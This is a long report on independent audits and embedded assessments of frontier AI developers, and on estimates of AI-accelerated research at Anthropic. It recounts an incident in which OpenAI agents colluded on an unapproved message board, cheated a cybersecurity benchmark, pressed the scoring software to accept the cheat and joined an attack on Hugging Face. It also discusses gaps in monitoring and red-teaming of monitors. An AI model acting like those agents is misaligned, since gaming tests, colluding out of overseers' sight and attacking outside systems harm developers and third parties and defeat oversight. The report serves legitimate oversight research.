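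Some proposed solutions use cryptography. With a zero-knowledge proof, for example, a company could prove a statement about its private data without revealing the data. These proofs still need too much computation to be practical at scale. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tested a system that keeps both the model and the evaluator's tests confidential, but only on small models that no customer uses.

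Brundage and colleagues reply that developers should start pilots now, using simpler methods where they can. Companies could vet auditors thoroughly, divide secrets among them, and reward whistleblowers. These measures would be hard to expand to the whole industry, but they could show which technical tools auditors need most. The researchers thought that if enough investment began soon, AAL-2 could be ready by mid-2026, AAL-3 possibly by early 2027, and AAL-4 possibly by late 2027. Their estimate for AAL-2 depended partly on standard methods, which Krywko found were still missing in September.

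This is a reasonable plan for making companies easier to inspect, but it leaves a scientific problem unsolved. Auditors with access to every file still could not certify a model as trustworthy if nobody knew how to tell whether it was. Brundage and colleagues list unknown weaknesses in alignment techniques among the uncertainties that would remain at AAL-3. Buhl and colleagues wrote in 2024 that nobody yet knew how to reliably assure the safety of systems with much more dangerous capabilities. Under their burden of proof, a developer with such a system would have to limit its use or wait.

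### Too few reviewers

Brundage and colleagues estimated that specialised nonprofits and government institutes employed only a few hundred people full-time to evaluate the safety of frontier AI. METR had 35 staff in August 2026 and offered salaries of up to $503,000, according to the Chinese financial site 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026), which summarised a Business Insider report. Its founder, Beth Barnes, said METR could raise the money it needed but could not find enough people.

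Deeper reviews make the shortage worse because they need more kinds of expertise. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko that an audit team must match the development team role for role, because it can't properly check the work of any role it lacks. If ten developers each needed a permanent team of 20, that would require 200 people, a large part of the existing workforce.

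Demand for auditors is rising too. *Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem* (Irwin, 2026) reports that a Massachusetts bill would require independent evaluations of catastrophic risk about every four months and yearly compliance audits.

To find more reviewers, Brundage and colleagues propose an accreditation programme with specialities such as biosecurity and AI control. They would train academics, including graduate students, and let people without accreditation do limited technical work under a lead auditor. Large accounting and security firms could work alongside specialist groups on the same audit. The researchers also want carefully limited legal protection for auditors who act in good faith, because a small firm might otherwise refuse to examine the riskiest systems for fear of a lawsuit.

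They think these measures could provide broad coverage at the lower levels, but that auditors could not immediately meet demand if every developer wanted the highest level. Nat Purser of AVERI, the nonprofit institute that Brundage launched to promote frontier AI auditing, told Irwin that the challenge could be overcome but would need a concerted effort. Brundage writes in *The Launch of AVERI* that the institute aims to get the first audits started through pilots, not to carry out large numbers of them.

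If deep reviews are required before there are enough reviewers, many could be superficial. Brundage and colleagues warn that excessive demand encourages auditors to cut corners, and they want regular public estimates of how many good audits the field can do. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a badly designed system could protect AI companies more than people. A weak audit with an impressive name could protect a company by giving it a certificate to cite after an accident.

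In the short term, a regulator could reserve the few qualified teams for models that are too capable for an inability argument. Weaker models would get shorter reviews, and the teams would have time to examine the stronger models' safeguards properly.

### The cost to smaller companies

Brundage and colleagues estimate, with very high uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000–$600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more. AAL-3 and AAL-4 could cost several million dollars a year. These sums would be negligible for a company that spends billions on computing, but a single AAL-1 audit would take 6–12% of a start-up's $5 million budget. They accept that some small companies might abandon a product rather than pay, which would leave more of the market to large firms.

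They reply that audits also have commercial benefits, because customers and insurers may prefer a developer whose claims someone has checked. Automation could make audits cheaper, although auditors may have to spend the savings on more thorough tests as the risks grow. They also suggest that regulators with technical expertise could quickly exempt companies whose systems do not justify the burden.

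Buhl and colleagues similarly argue for limiting the most demanding reviews to a few developers. Fixed rules usually cost less to follow and give companies more legal certainty, while safety cases suit new and dangerous systems for which nobody knows the right rules. Frontier developers can generally afford the extra work, though Buhl and colleagues are unsure whether frontier AI will remain limited to a handful of companies.

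Exemptions could also leave dangerous specialised models unreviewed, so Brundage and colleagues suggest additional thresholds for specific risks. If a start-up's model crossed one, its review would cost about as much as a large developer's, and they have not settled who should pay.

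## Giving outside reviewers access inside the company

Much of the evidence needed for a deep review never leaves the developer's offices, so embedded assessments bring reviewers to it. Charnock and colleagues define these as assessments in which independent evaluators get access to a developer's systems, staff and documents comparable to that of employees who do similar risk work. The evaluators usually work on site. They could in theory work remotely, as some employees do, but the developer would then have less control over sensitive material, and the evaluators would learn less from being around its staff.

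### What testing from outside misses

In most outside evaluations, the developer lets evaluators send questions and tasks to a model over the internet. For GPT-5, OpenAI arranged outside tests of long autonomous work, scheming, deception, laboratory planning and cyberattacks. Such tests can reveal a lot about a model but little about the company. Apollo Research says a company's working practices and safeguards often matter as much to the risk as its model does.

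A company can also send information to outside reviewers. For METR's exercise in February and March 2026, four companies gave it non-public information about how they used and monitored AI, along with access to their most capable internal models and the models' written reasoning. This was much more than an ordinary test provides. But METR depended largely on the companies' own accounts of how well their monitoring worked, except at Anthropic, where a METR staff member had tested the monitoring directly.

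A developer could build a copy of its monitoring system for remote evaluators to test. But the evaluators would have trouble verifying that the copy matched the real system, and the developer would have to update it whenever the real one changed. Charnock and colleagues think this might be more work than letting the evaluators in.

Working on site can also protect secrets. Remote evaluators need passwords or keys that work over the internet, and a thief who stole the most powerful ones might be able to copy a model's weights or remove its safety controls. Attackers already target evaluators. METR (2026) described two near misses. In March 2026, attackers stole a key for using public models and ran up a large bill. In May, others probed METR's systems and tried but failed to reach internal data. METR believes that neither group got anything sensitive. If evaluators work on the developer's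 computers, a break-in at the evaluators' office exposes less.

Reviewers who are already inside when something goes wrong can start investigating sooner, because they know the systems and have signed the legal agreements.

### Infrastructure, staff and documents

Access to infrastructure lets reviewers test the systems the company actually uses, including its monitoring, internal models, training environments and the sandboxes (closed environments) in which its agents run. Reviewers can send harmless test activity through the live monitoring system and see whether it appears in the records. They can also check settings that outsiders wouldn't otherwise see, such as whether monitors can read an agent's written reasoning. METR found that monitors caught 80% of bad behaviour on average when they could read this reasoning, but only 52% when they couldn't. Reviewers therefore need to know which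 kind of monitor the company runs, and where.

Reviewers with access inside the company can interview staff, watch demonstrations, attend meetings and read internal messages. Staff can explain why a system works as it does and what worries them about it. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, says in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that employees "help you find your blind spots". An engineer may also mention a concern over lunch that she has never raised with her managers.

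Reviewers can use documents to learn what happened before they arrived. For example, incident logs can show how long a warning waited before anybody looked at it. The handling of warnings needs outside attention. Charnock and colleagues report that Anthropic has not extensively evaluated the human-review stage of its monitoring, and sometimes updates the filters on warnings without checking whether they now discard more real problems.

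Reviewers learn most by comparing all of this evidence. OpenAI had reported that its monitoring missed less than 0.1% of internal agent traffic, yet a gap in that monitoring kept the company from noticing the Hugging Face break-in. The figure would have reassured a reviewer who had only the document. Being able to question the engineers as well would have let the reviewer ask which traffic the monitoring missed, since a tiny share can include some of the most dangerous work.

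### The terms of an assessment

Charnock and colleagues want the company and the reviewers to agree on access, security, independence and legal protection before work begins.

The proposed standard is that reviewers get the same access as employees who assess the same risks, or as senior alignment researchers. If the employee who writes the monitoring section of the company's risk report can open the incident log, the reviewer should be able to open it too. Reviewers should also get anything else they ask for, unless the company has a specific reason to refuse and tells them what it is. This still leaves a lot out of reach, because an employee who studies monitoring may have no access to model weights or business plans. Another weakness is that if a company withholds something from its own risk staff, reviewers with equal access won't see it either.

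The security rules cover what reviewers may take away. European Central Bank inspectors work in a lockable room at the bank and can read its systems but not change them. In patent lawsuits, experts read the other side's source code on that side's own computers. An AI company can give reviewers company laptops, log what they open, and screen any notes they take out. But close supervision can make a review worse. Employees may speak less freely in front of an escort, and the company can tell what reviewers suspect from a log of their searches.

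Evaluators also have their own confidentiality rules. At METR, only researchers working on an evaluation can see what an unreleased model produces, and everyone refers to the model by an animal codename such as "playful-panda" (METR, 2026).

Independent reviewers gain nothing from a favourable conclusion and decide for themselves what to conclude. The company may ask them to remove secrets from a report, but not to remove a finding because it is embarrassing.

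Legal protection is necessary because a court may later demand information that reviewers have learned. A US federal court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a security consultant's report on its data breach. An AI company can require reviewers to warn it of such a demand, where the law allows, and to ask the court to keep sensitive material confidential. Charnock and colleagues worry that as long as assessments are voluntary, a company that lets reviewers in takes on legal risks it could avoid by refusing.

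An exit clause could let a developer withdraw from a review before the reviewers publish. This might persuade a nervous company to take part, but it would also let the company suppress the most important findings. Reviewers should therefore at least keep the right to announce that the company withdrew.

### METR's three weeks at Anthropic

METR carried out the first embedded assessment of a frontier developer's internal systems in March 2026. One staff member spent three weeks red-teaming part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its own agents.

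The evaluator found several weaknesses that Anthropic had not known about. Anthropic has since fixed some of them, and METR (2026) did not think any severely undermined the company's risk report. According to Charnock and colleagues, METR described one weakness as "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. A remote tester would probably have missed it, so it is the best evidence so far that working inside the company made a difference.

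The pilot was small. It examined which activity the monitoring covers and how accurately it recognises bad behaviour, but METR did not report testing what happens after an alarm. Even a monitor that caught everything would be useless if nobody read its warnings in time. The findings also describe the system only as it was in March.

Few people saw the results at first. METR gave Anthropic a 26-page report and showed a redacted version to some of its own staff. It published more detailed findings in May, in its wider report on four companies.

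### The Hugging Face break-in and six days at OpenAI

The second embedded assessment followed an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI was running agents on ExploitGym, a cybersecurity test, with each agent in a separate sandbox. According to Greenblatt (2026), about 1,200 of them helped each other cheat through a message board that OpenAI had not approved. Within four hours they had developed a cheat that worked across the whole test. They then spent days trying to get the scoring software to accept their cheating. The attack on Hugging Face, which 700 agents joined, grew out of this effort.

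OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to investigate how the agents had behaved. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, the investigators, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), report working on OpenAI's premises for a total of six days instead of the two they had planned.

The three investigators had roughly 1,300 transcripts of agents' work and 1.2 million message-board entries to review. (*AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (Axios, 2026) puts the number of messages at more than 70,000, apparently because it counts something narrower.) If each had read one entry every ten seconds for eight hours a day, together they would have read about 52,000 entries in six days, or 4% of the total. They therefore gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which cost roughly $400,000. That is within the range Brundage and colleagues estimated for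 an entire audit at their lowest assurance level.

The AI agents were often unreliable, and checking their work is hard at this scale. If the investigators had read 100 randomly chosen entries that the AI had marked as harmless and found no mistakes, the true error rate could still have been about 3%, or up to 36,000 misjudged entries out of 1.2 million.

The investigators also faced limits that more analysis could not have overcome. They could not question the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data. They estimated that about 10% of the agents' activity was missing from the transcripts, and in roughly 7% of the transcripts they reviewed, the record did not match what the agents had done.

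OpenAI also set the dates the analysis covered. These were 7–13 July according to Fortune (2026), but 26 June to 13 July according to the published report. Either way, the investigators' assignment did not include what the agents did after 13 July. The investigators said that, apart from the removals they noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions. Their 91-page report came out on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's 37-page account.

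The investigation produced a detailed public account of how the agents had worked together, which outsiders could not have compiled on their own. It was much weaker as a check on OpenAI, because the company chose the investigators, the period and the data.

OpenAI has said the incident slowed its model development and caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Charnock and colleagues argue that embedded reviewers could spare developers some of this cost and delay by finding weaknesses earlier. METR's pilot at Anthropic makes that plausible, but nobody can know whether a small team at OpenAI in June would have looked in the right place.

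### Anthropic's arrangement of October 2026

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on every frontier company to give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", and committed Anthropic to doing so at once. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes the promise in full. The evaluators would check that the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess the alignment of finished models and of the training process. Amodei compared them to the supervisors who work inside some banks.

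Anthropic announced on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that it had begun giving a six-person METR team this kind of access. It has given the team company equipment and desks. The Japanese editor 春夏冬 (2026) reported in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* that the team has almost the same access to internal tools and systems as Anthropic's own risk-assessment team.

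METR will publish its risk assessments, and Anthropic cannot veto its conclusions, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic can still require METR to redact some sensitive findings (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). METR has also completed an eleven-week study of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research.

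On access and publication, this comes close to what Amodei promised and roughly meets the parity standard. The comparison with banks is less convincing because a bank can't dismiss its supervisors. Anthropic let METR in voluntarily and, as Gyges objects, can revoke METR's authority whenever it likes, even if a public promise makes that embarrassing.

Anthropic has a second embedded evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture, whose AI business Faculty will test models, their alignment and their safeguards. Anthropic wrote in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that it and Accenture each expected to invest at least $1 billion in this area over five years. It also acknowledged that no standards yet existed for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report. SecureBio is also working with Anthropic as an evaluator, and Anthropic has begun talks with others,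 including Hugging Face.

### OpenAI's first phase

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised on 12 September to give independent evaluators employee-like access too. Two months later, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo Research and METR had worked with OpenAI before on testing its models. The other two are Transluce and Goodfire, which studies how AI models work internally.

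| Reviewer | What it examines at OpenAI | Main terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models, to monitor and correct training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some publication |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far | METR sets its own priorities within that run; a further assessment of monitoring is agreed only provisionally |
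| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks from early December; no published results on models that only OpenAI uses |

Some of this access goes well beyond ordinary outside testing. METR can sample intermediate versions of a model from the training run and read OpenAI's records of the model's misbehaviour. Apollo Research can examine training data and unreleased models, and can publicly explain the limits of its work.

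The access is still narrower than Altman promised. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes it as "not comparable" to employee-level or employee-like access. Transluce's staff can use a handful of models and see selected tests, and OpenAI decides whether they get more. Transluce plans to publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused, so readers can judge how much the limits mattered.

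Transluce's agreement also bars it from publishing results on internal-only models, although it will have access to at least one. Outsiders know least about these models, which may be more capable than anything on sale. The public might not learn about a serious problem in such a model unless OpenAI released the model or disclosed the problem. But the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full findings, so someone with authority over the company will see them.

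OpenAI's rules on talking to employees have drawn the most criticism. If an employee OpenAI hasn't approved in advance approaches Apollo Research's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Apollo Research also can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or the team can establish it independently. For example, if an engineer said that her colleagues routinely ignore alarms, Apollo Research could look for evidence in the logs. If it found none and OpenAI declined to confirm the claim, it could report only that OpenAI had declined and how this limited its conclusions.

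An employee who knows this may decide not to speak. Von Arx told NPR that only two of the four groups seemed to be allowed to talk to staff, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that there were no standards yet for embedded assessments, that reviewers could ask to speak to more employees, and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said the company was already giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

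Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators and OpenAI's decision to invite them voluntarily. He thinks the programme may well satisfy the White House accord, but not Altman's pledge, and he notes that OpenAI cited the accord in its announcement and left out the pledge. He hopes the pilot is a step towards the fuller access Altman promised. This hope has some support, since Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow up in early 2027 with broader and deeper access, but have not settled the details.

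Anthropic gives one team of reviewers broad access, and that team can follow a problem from one system to another, while OpenAI has four groups that each examine a separate part. OpenAI therefore gets a wider range of expertise and depends less on its relationship with any one evaluator, but all four groups could miss a fault that falls between their assignments.

### Trade secrets and staff time

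METR now works inside two competing companies, which shows why developers worry about leaks. Rules on laptops and notes can make it difficult for reviewers to copy files, but what they remember is harder to control. After months in an office, they know how the company's engineers approach problems and which ideas failed, and they may have overheard plans unrelated to their work.

Companies can reduce the risk by vetting reviewers, seating them away from unrelated projects and limiting their accounts to what the assessment requires. They can also impose a cooling-off period before a former reviewer may work for a competitor. Charnock and colleagues observe that reviewers under such a rule could pose less risk than the developer's own employees, who may be free to join a competitor directly.

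A one-year ban might be enough, because AI changes so quickly that many technical secrets could lose their value in that time. A much longer ban would protect the company a little better, but it would discourage good people from becoming reviewers, and METR already can't find enough of them.

Embedded assessments also take up the time of employees, who have to vet the reviewers, prepare their equipment, escort them where necessary and answer their questions. Much of this resembles what a company already does for any new employee, and the company can save more time by appointing one coordinator and reusing contracts. If six reviewers each took up five hours of employees' time a week, the total would be 30 hours, less than one full-time job. That is very little for a large company, but most of the questions would go to the same few safety and security engineers, who would notice the lost time.

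The burden on evaluators is heavier. The six people at Anthropic make up roughly a sixth of METR's staff. People who work inside one company have less time to test other companies' models or develop better methods.

### Keeping reviewers independent

Long stays can make reviewers too sympathetic to a company's staff, and Gyges argues that METR is already too close to Anthropic. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks METR would probably have to withdraw from reviewing Anthropic if it were held to the rules for accountants. He also thinks METR is too small for the job.

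METR found weaknesses at Anthropic that the company had missed, and published findings about them, which partly addresses this concern. Social ties also do less damage when a reviewer tests whether a monitor works than when she judges whether a risk is acceptable. But embedded reviewers have to make many such judgements about risk, and outsiders can't easily check them because the evidence is confidential.

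Money is another source of pressure. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* states that METR accepts no payment for this work, although companies have given it access and free use of their models. Transluce is taking no payment from OpenAI beyond computing costs, equipment and a place to work. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic does pay Accenture, and that Anthropic said when announcing the arrangement that pooled or government funding would be better. OpenAI reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's assignment looks a lot like contract work. He counts Goodfire's reported refusal to sell in its favour.

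Even evaluators who refuse payment need the companies to let them in. An organisation that has built its reputation on inside access has something to lose if a harsh report means it won't be invited back the next year. A law or a long contract that guaranteed access would remove this pressure.

Rotation can keep reviewers from growing too close to a company. If a team of six replaces one member every four months, each person stays for two years, and the team always has some reviewers who know the systems and some who have just arrived. Faster rotation would give reviewers and staff less time to become friends, but a reviewer may need months to understand a company's infrastructure, and more people would learn its secrets.

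Cooling-off periods can protect independence as well as secrets, because a reviewer who hopes to work for the company has a reason to please it. In the United States, certain senior bank examiners must wait a year before accepting paid work from a bank they supervised, and senior auditors face a similar wait before taking a senior financial job at a client. OpenAI's rules for embedded assessors include cooling-off periods and mandatory disclosure of conflicts of interest. Neither measure does much about existing friendships, but an evaluator can keep reviewers with friends at the company off the team.

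Companies can also influence reviewers' independence by choosing who comes in. Each member of Transluce's team needs OpenAI's approval, and OpenAI may screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Similarly, states must consent to each international nuclear inspector. Requiring approval is a reasonable way to keep out a spy or a competitor's future employee, but a company could also use it to keep out a known critic. Evaluators could discourage this by publishing how many of their people a company rejected and why.

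Colleagues who have never worked at the company can check the embedded team's findings. They could read the draft report, ask what evidence supports each conclusion and repeat part of the analysis. They would need to see some confidential material to do this properly, so the company has to agree to it in advance. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, has stressed that evaluators need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access, according to EconoTimes. If the embedded team writes its tests so that others can run them, a second team can compare the results without first spending months inside the company.

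## Reviewing AI research that is partly done by AI

The ability to speed up AI research matters more to the timing of reviews than any other AI capability, because it brings forward every other dangerous ability. Skill at finding software flaws, by comparison, makes one kind of harm more likely. When a model makes its developer's research faster, a review that could safely have waited eight months may have to start in four. Reviewers also have more to examine, because the same models write much of the code and run many of the experiments.

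### How much of the research AI does

OpenAI has published measures of how much research its agents do. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, these include how often agents succeed at research tasks and how often people have to step in, broken down by estimated task length.

It is hard to infer agents' ability from their success rates when researchers choose which tasks to delegate. The success rate will understate improvement if researchers delegate harder work as the agents improve, and overstate it if researchers learn to avoid tasks that agents fail at.

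Completing a project is also much harder than completing a single task. An agent with a 50% chance of success at each task would complete five in a row only about 3% of the time (0.5^5). With an 80% chance at each, it would complete all five 33% of the time. But a researcher can step in when the agent gets stuck, so agents can save a lot of time long before they can run projects alone.

The same paper summarises similar measures that Anthropic has published. In August 2026, Claude "led" 26% of the company's research and development work, meaning that it did most of a task from a general request while a person supervised, corrected and approved the result. Claude was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of the work.

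Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* that its engineers each produced eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026. It warned that this almost certainly overstated the productivity gain, since the number of lines does not measure their quality.

According to *Comprehension Audits*, neither company has proposed a level at which such figures would lead to limits on its research. The figures are still useful to reviewers, and some proposals would have developers disclose them every quarter. But a reviewer who learns that agents now succeed more often must also decide whether the next review should come sooner.

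### Anthropic's claim to be below twofold

Anthropic's threshold for automated research, a doubling of the pace of progress that automation plausibly explains, is easier to connect to timing.

Anthropic assesses its position in its risk reports. In May, METR (2026) published a review of the claims about automated research in the first report, from February. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used its models. METR objected that the sample was too small and the answer options too coarse, and that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a no. It also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before automating all of it. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low, but it needed other evidence to reach that conclusion, including its own tests of the model.

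Anthropic's second risk report, published on 14 August 2026, covers February to July. According to a commentary on its security findings, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company still rated the risk from automated research as "low", but less confidently, because its models had reached the top of its best task-based tests. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that abilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure in public models too.

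Anthropic acknowledged in August that Claude wrote a "large majority" of the code added to its main codebases. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that the company believed AI had significantly sped up its research but had not yet doubled its speed.

Anthropic expressed more doubt in a private version, which METR read. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic's central estimate was a speed-up of just below two. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but that a speed-up of more than two seemed plausible. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

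METR published its review of the August report on 5 November. It agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but thought those models had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. These judgements are compatible, because an early warning should come while there is still time to prepare. But the public did not learn of the possible crossing until nearly four months after 15 July.

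### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR published a second report on the same day, based on a much larger investigation. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines whether Anthropic's progress had sped up and how much of the change was due to AI. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time people worked on the assessment for eleven weeks, between 12 August and 29 October. METR's staff held about 15 interviews with Anthropic's staff and studied internal data on benchmark results, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI.

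METR could also see Anthropic's own analyses of the speed-up and its forecasts for a future model, according to the assessment as quoted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, which then builds even better AI.) Anthropic could refuse individual requests, but Brinsa reports that the access exceeded METR's expectations. METR did not ask to use the unreleased models itself, and Anthropic did not offer, so METR relied on Anthropic's benchmark scores for them.

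METR could date each model's score by when most Anthropic employees got access to the model, which let it include models the company never released. Mowshowitz argues that with public models alone, someone could see a single jump with Claude Mythos Preview and otherwise no change in pace. That explanation is hard to sustain once the internal models are included. Adding the latest of them raised the estimated speed-up to about 1.9, from the figure of about 1.7 that Anthropic had published with an earlier model.

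Most of the METR team concluded that by October 2026, Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. This estimate applies to well-specified tasks, where success can be clearly defined. The team would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

Ryan Greenblatt, a well-informed outsider who helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in, had predicted a smaller speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year, according to Mowshowitz. A regulator who used that forecast to set review dates would have set them too late.

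### How firm the estimate is

The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Anthropic's scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

The interval understates the uncertainty. Brinsa explains that it covers uncertainty in each model's score, but not in the choice of which models to include. METR also had to assume a distribution for the difficulty of benchmark tasks. Other reasonable assumptions gave speed-ups from 1.1 to 2.9, and most fitted the data about equally well.

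When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which could account for part of the apparent acceleration. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do, which would make comparisons on the same tests misleading. These explanations have different implications for how fast Anthropic is moving, and the benchmark results alone do not show which is right.

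In a post on *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist doubts that AI doing research caused Anthropic's progress to speed up. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in pace in 2024, around the time it introduced reasoning models, which developers train to work through problems step by step. Nobody attributed that change to AI doing research, because the agents of the time were not good enough. Anthropic's progress did not speed up this way in 2024, but it did by a similar factor in late 2025. On this reading, Anthropic got the same benefit from the same kind of training a year later.

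METR accepts part of this account. It judged that causes other than AI probably played a large role in the acceleration in late 2025, although it confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as one of them. But it thought that by October 2026 AI was responsible for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%. The 80% figure was a subjective estimate with substantial uncertainty, and Anthropic's staff did not agree on it.

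Scores from the next year should help to distinguish the two explanations. If AI is driving the acceleration, the pace should keep rising as models become better researchers, but if reasoning training caused it, the pace should level off, as OpenAI's did. A developer can't wait a year to set its next review date, and it doesn't need to, because the safe interval between reviews depends on how fast its models improve, and they are improving faster whatever the cause.

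### Different meanings of "twice as fast"

Anthropic's public claim in August and METR's estimate in November use different baselines, so they contradict each other less than they seem to. METR compared Anthropic's progress with the company's own past, while Anthropic compared research done with AI to the same research done without it.

Suppose a company's rate of progress has doubled from 1 to 2, and AI caused 80% of the increase. Without AI, the rate would be 1.2, so AI multiplies it by about 1.7 (2 ÷ 1.2). The company could therefore correctly report a speed-up from AI of less than two even though its progress had doubled.

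Anthropic's threshold uses a different baseline from METR's, the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much. METR's comparison period was relatively slow for Anthropic, which could make the later increase look larger. If the fastest sustained rate was 20% higher than the average for METR's period, a 1.9-fold speed-up would shrink to about 1.6-fold (1.9 ÷ 1.2). The threshold also counts acceleration that Anthropic expects, so a measured 1.6 would not prove that the company was below the threshold.

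In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) argues that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. She works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version. That same week, Anthropic wrote in a filing for its stock-market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Zinner reported that Anthropic declared the threshold met on 10 November, based on expected future models.

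For a company preparing to sell shares, rapid progress may attract investors, but meeting the threshold brings extra safety work. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) also points out that Anthropic's chief executive called on the industry to slow down while METR's assessment was under way. These mixed incentives are another reason to let an outside body decide when the company has met the threshold.

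### Why researchers must speed up even more

Cotra argues that AI would have to make researchers much more than twice as productive to double the pace of progress.

The first step is to separate the effect of better algorithms from that of more computing power. In Anthropic's example, doubling the pace turns a ninefold yearly gain into an 81-fold one. If compute still triples, algorithms have to become 27 times as efficient (81 ÷ 3), which is three years of improvement at the normal threefold rate (3 × 3 × 3). Cotra uses somewhat different assumptions and estimates that algorithms must improve two to three times as fast.

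The second step concerns how researchers find better algorithms, which takes both labour and computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally, so the rate of discovery is proportional to √(*L* × *K*), where *L* is labour and *K* is experimental compute. If *K* stays the same, doubling the rate of discovery takes four times as much labour, and tripling it takes nine times as much.

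Discoveries also get harder as researchers use up the easier ideas. Cotra raises her estimate to about ten to allow for this, but stresses that it is very uncertain. Anthropic staff who voted in informal emoji polls on Slack thought, on average, that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as fast. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence, and people are often poor judges of their own productivity. More concretely, one researcher told METR that staff used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to program, and that they now try far more of them.

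Even if researchers do their desk work twelve times faster, research may progress only twice as fast, because experiments still have to wait for chips. But outside reviewers are limited mostly by their own working time. If Anthropic's researchers really do ten days of work in a day, they do more than a year's work during a six-week review (42 × 10 = 420 days).

Cotra also warns that the acceleration could compound, with better models speeding up the research that produces their successors. If it does, a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. This is much less certain than METR's estimate of the current pace because it depends on there being no bottleneck. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

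### What the speed-up does to review dates

Reviewers can use METR's range to set review dates. In the earlier example, a model is 10.5 points below a capability threshold, on an index that used to rise by 14 points a year. The faster the index now rises, the sooner a one-month review has to start.

| Pace compared with the old rate | Time until models reach the threshold | Latest start for a one-month review |
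|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 9 months | 8 months |
| 1.1 times (lowest alternative estimate) | 8.2 months | 7.2 months |
| 1.4 times (all developers' models) | 6.4 months | 5.4 months |
| 1.9 times (METR's main analysis) | 4.7 months | 3.7 months |
| 2.9 times (highest alternative estimate) | 3.1 months | 2.1 months |

In this example, the longest interval Anthropic allows between risk reports, six months, would be too long in the last three rows, and even the shortest, three months, would be too long in the last row. A cautious developer would plan for the higher estimates.

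The table assumes that the pace stays the same after the test. If the pace started at 1.9 times the old rate and rose by 5% every month, models would reach the threshold about two weeks sooner. Uncertainty about the current pace therefore matters more than compounding over a single interval. Compounding would matter much more over several years, so the developer should recalculate the interval after every review.

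Reviews also have to get faster. METR's assessment took eleven weeks, and Anthropic would have made about five months' worth of progress in that time if it were working at twice its old pace. METR published its findings a week after finishing, which is quick for an audit, so further time savings would have to come mainly from the fieldwork, for example by keeping a team that already knows the data at the company.

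### What the redactions hide

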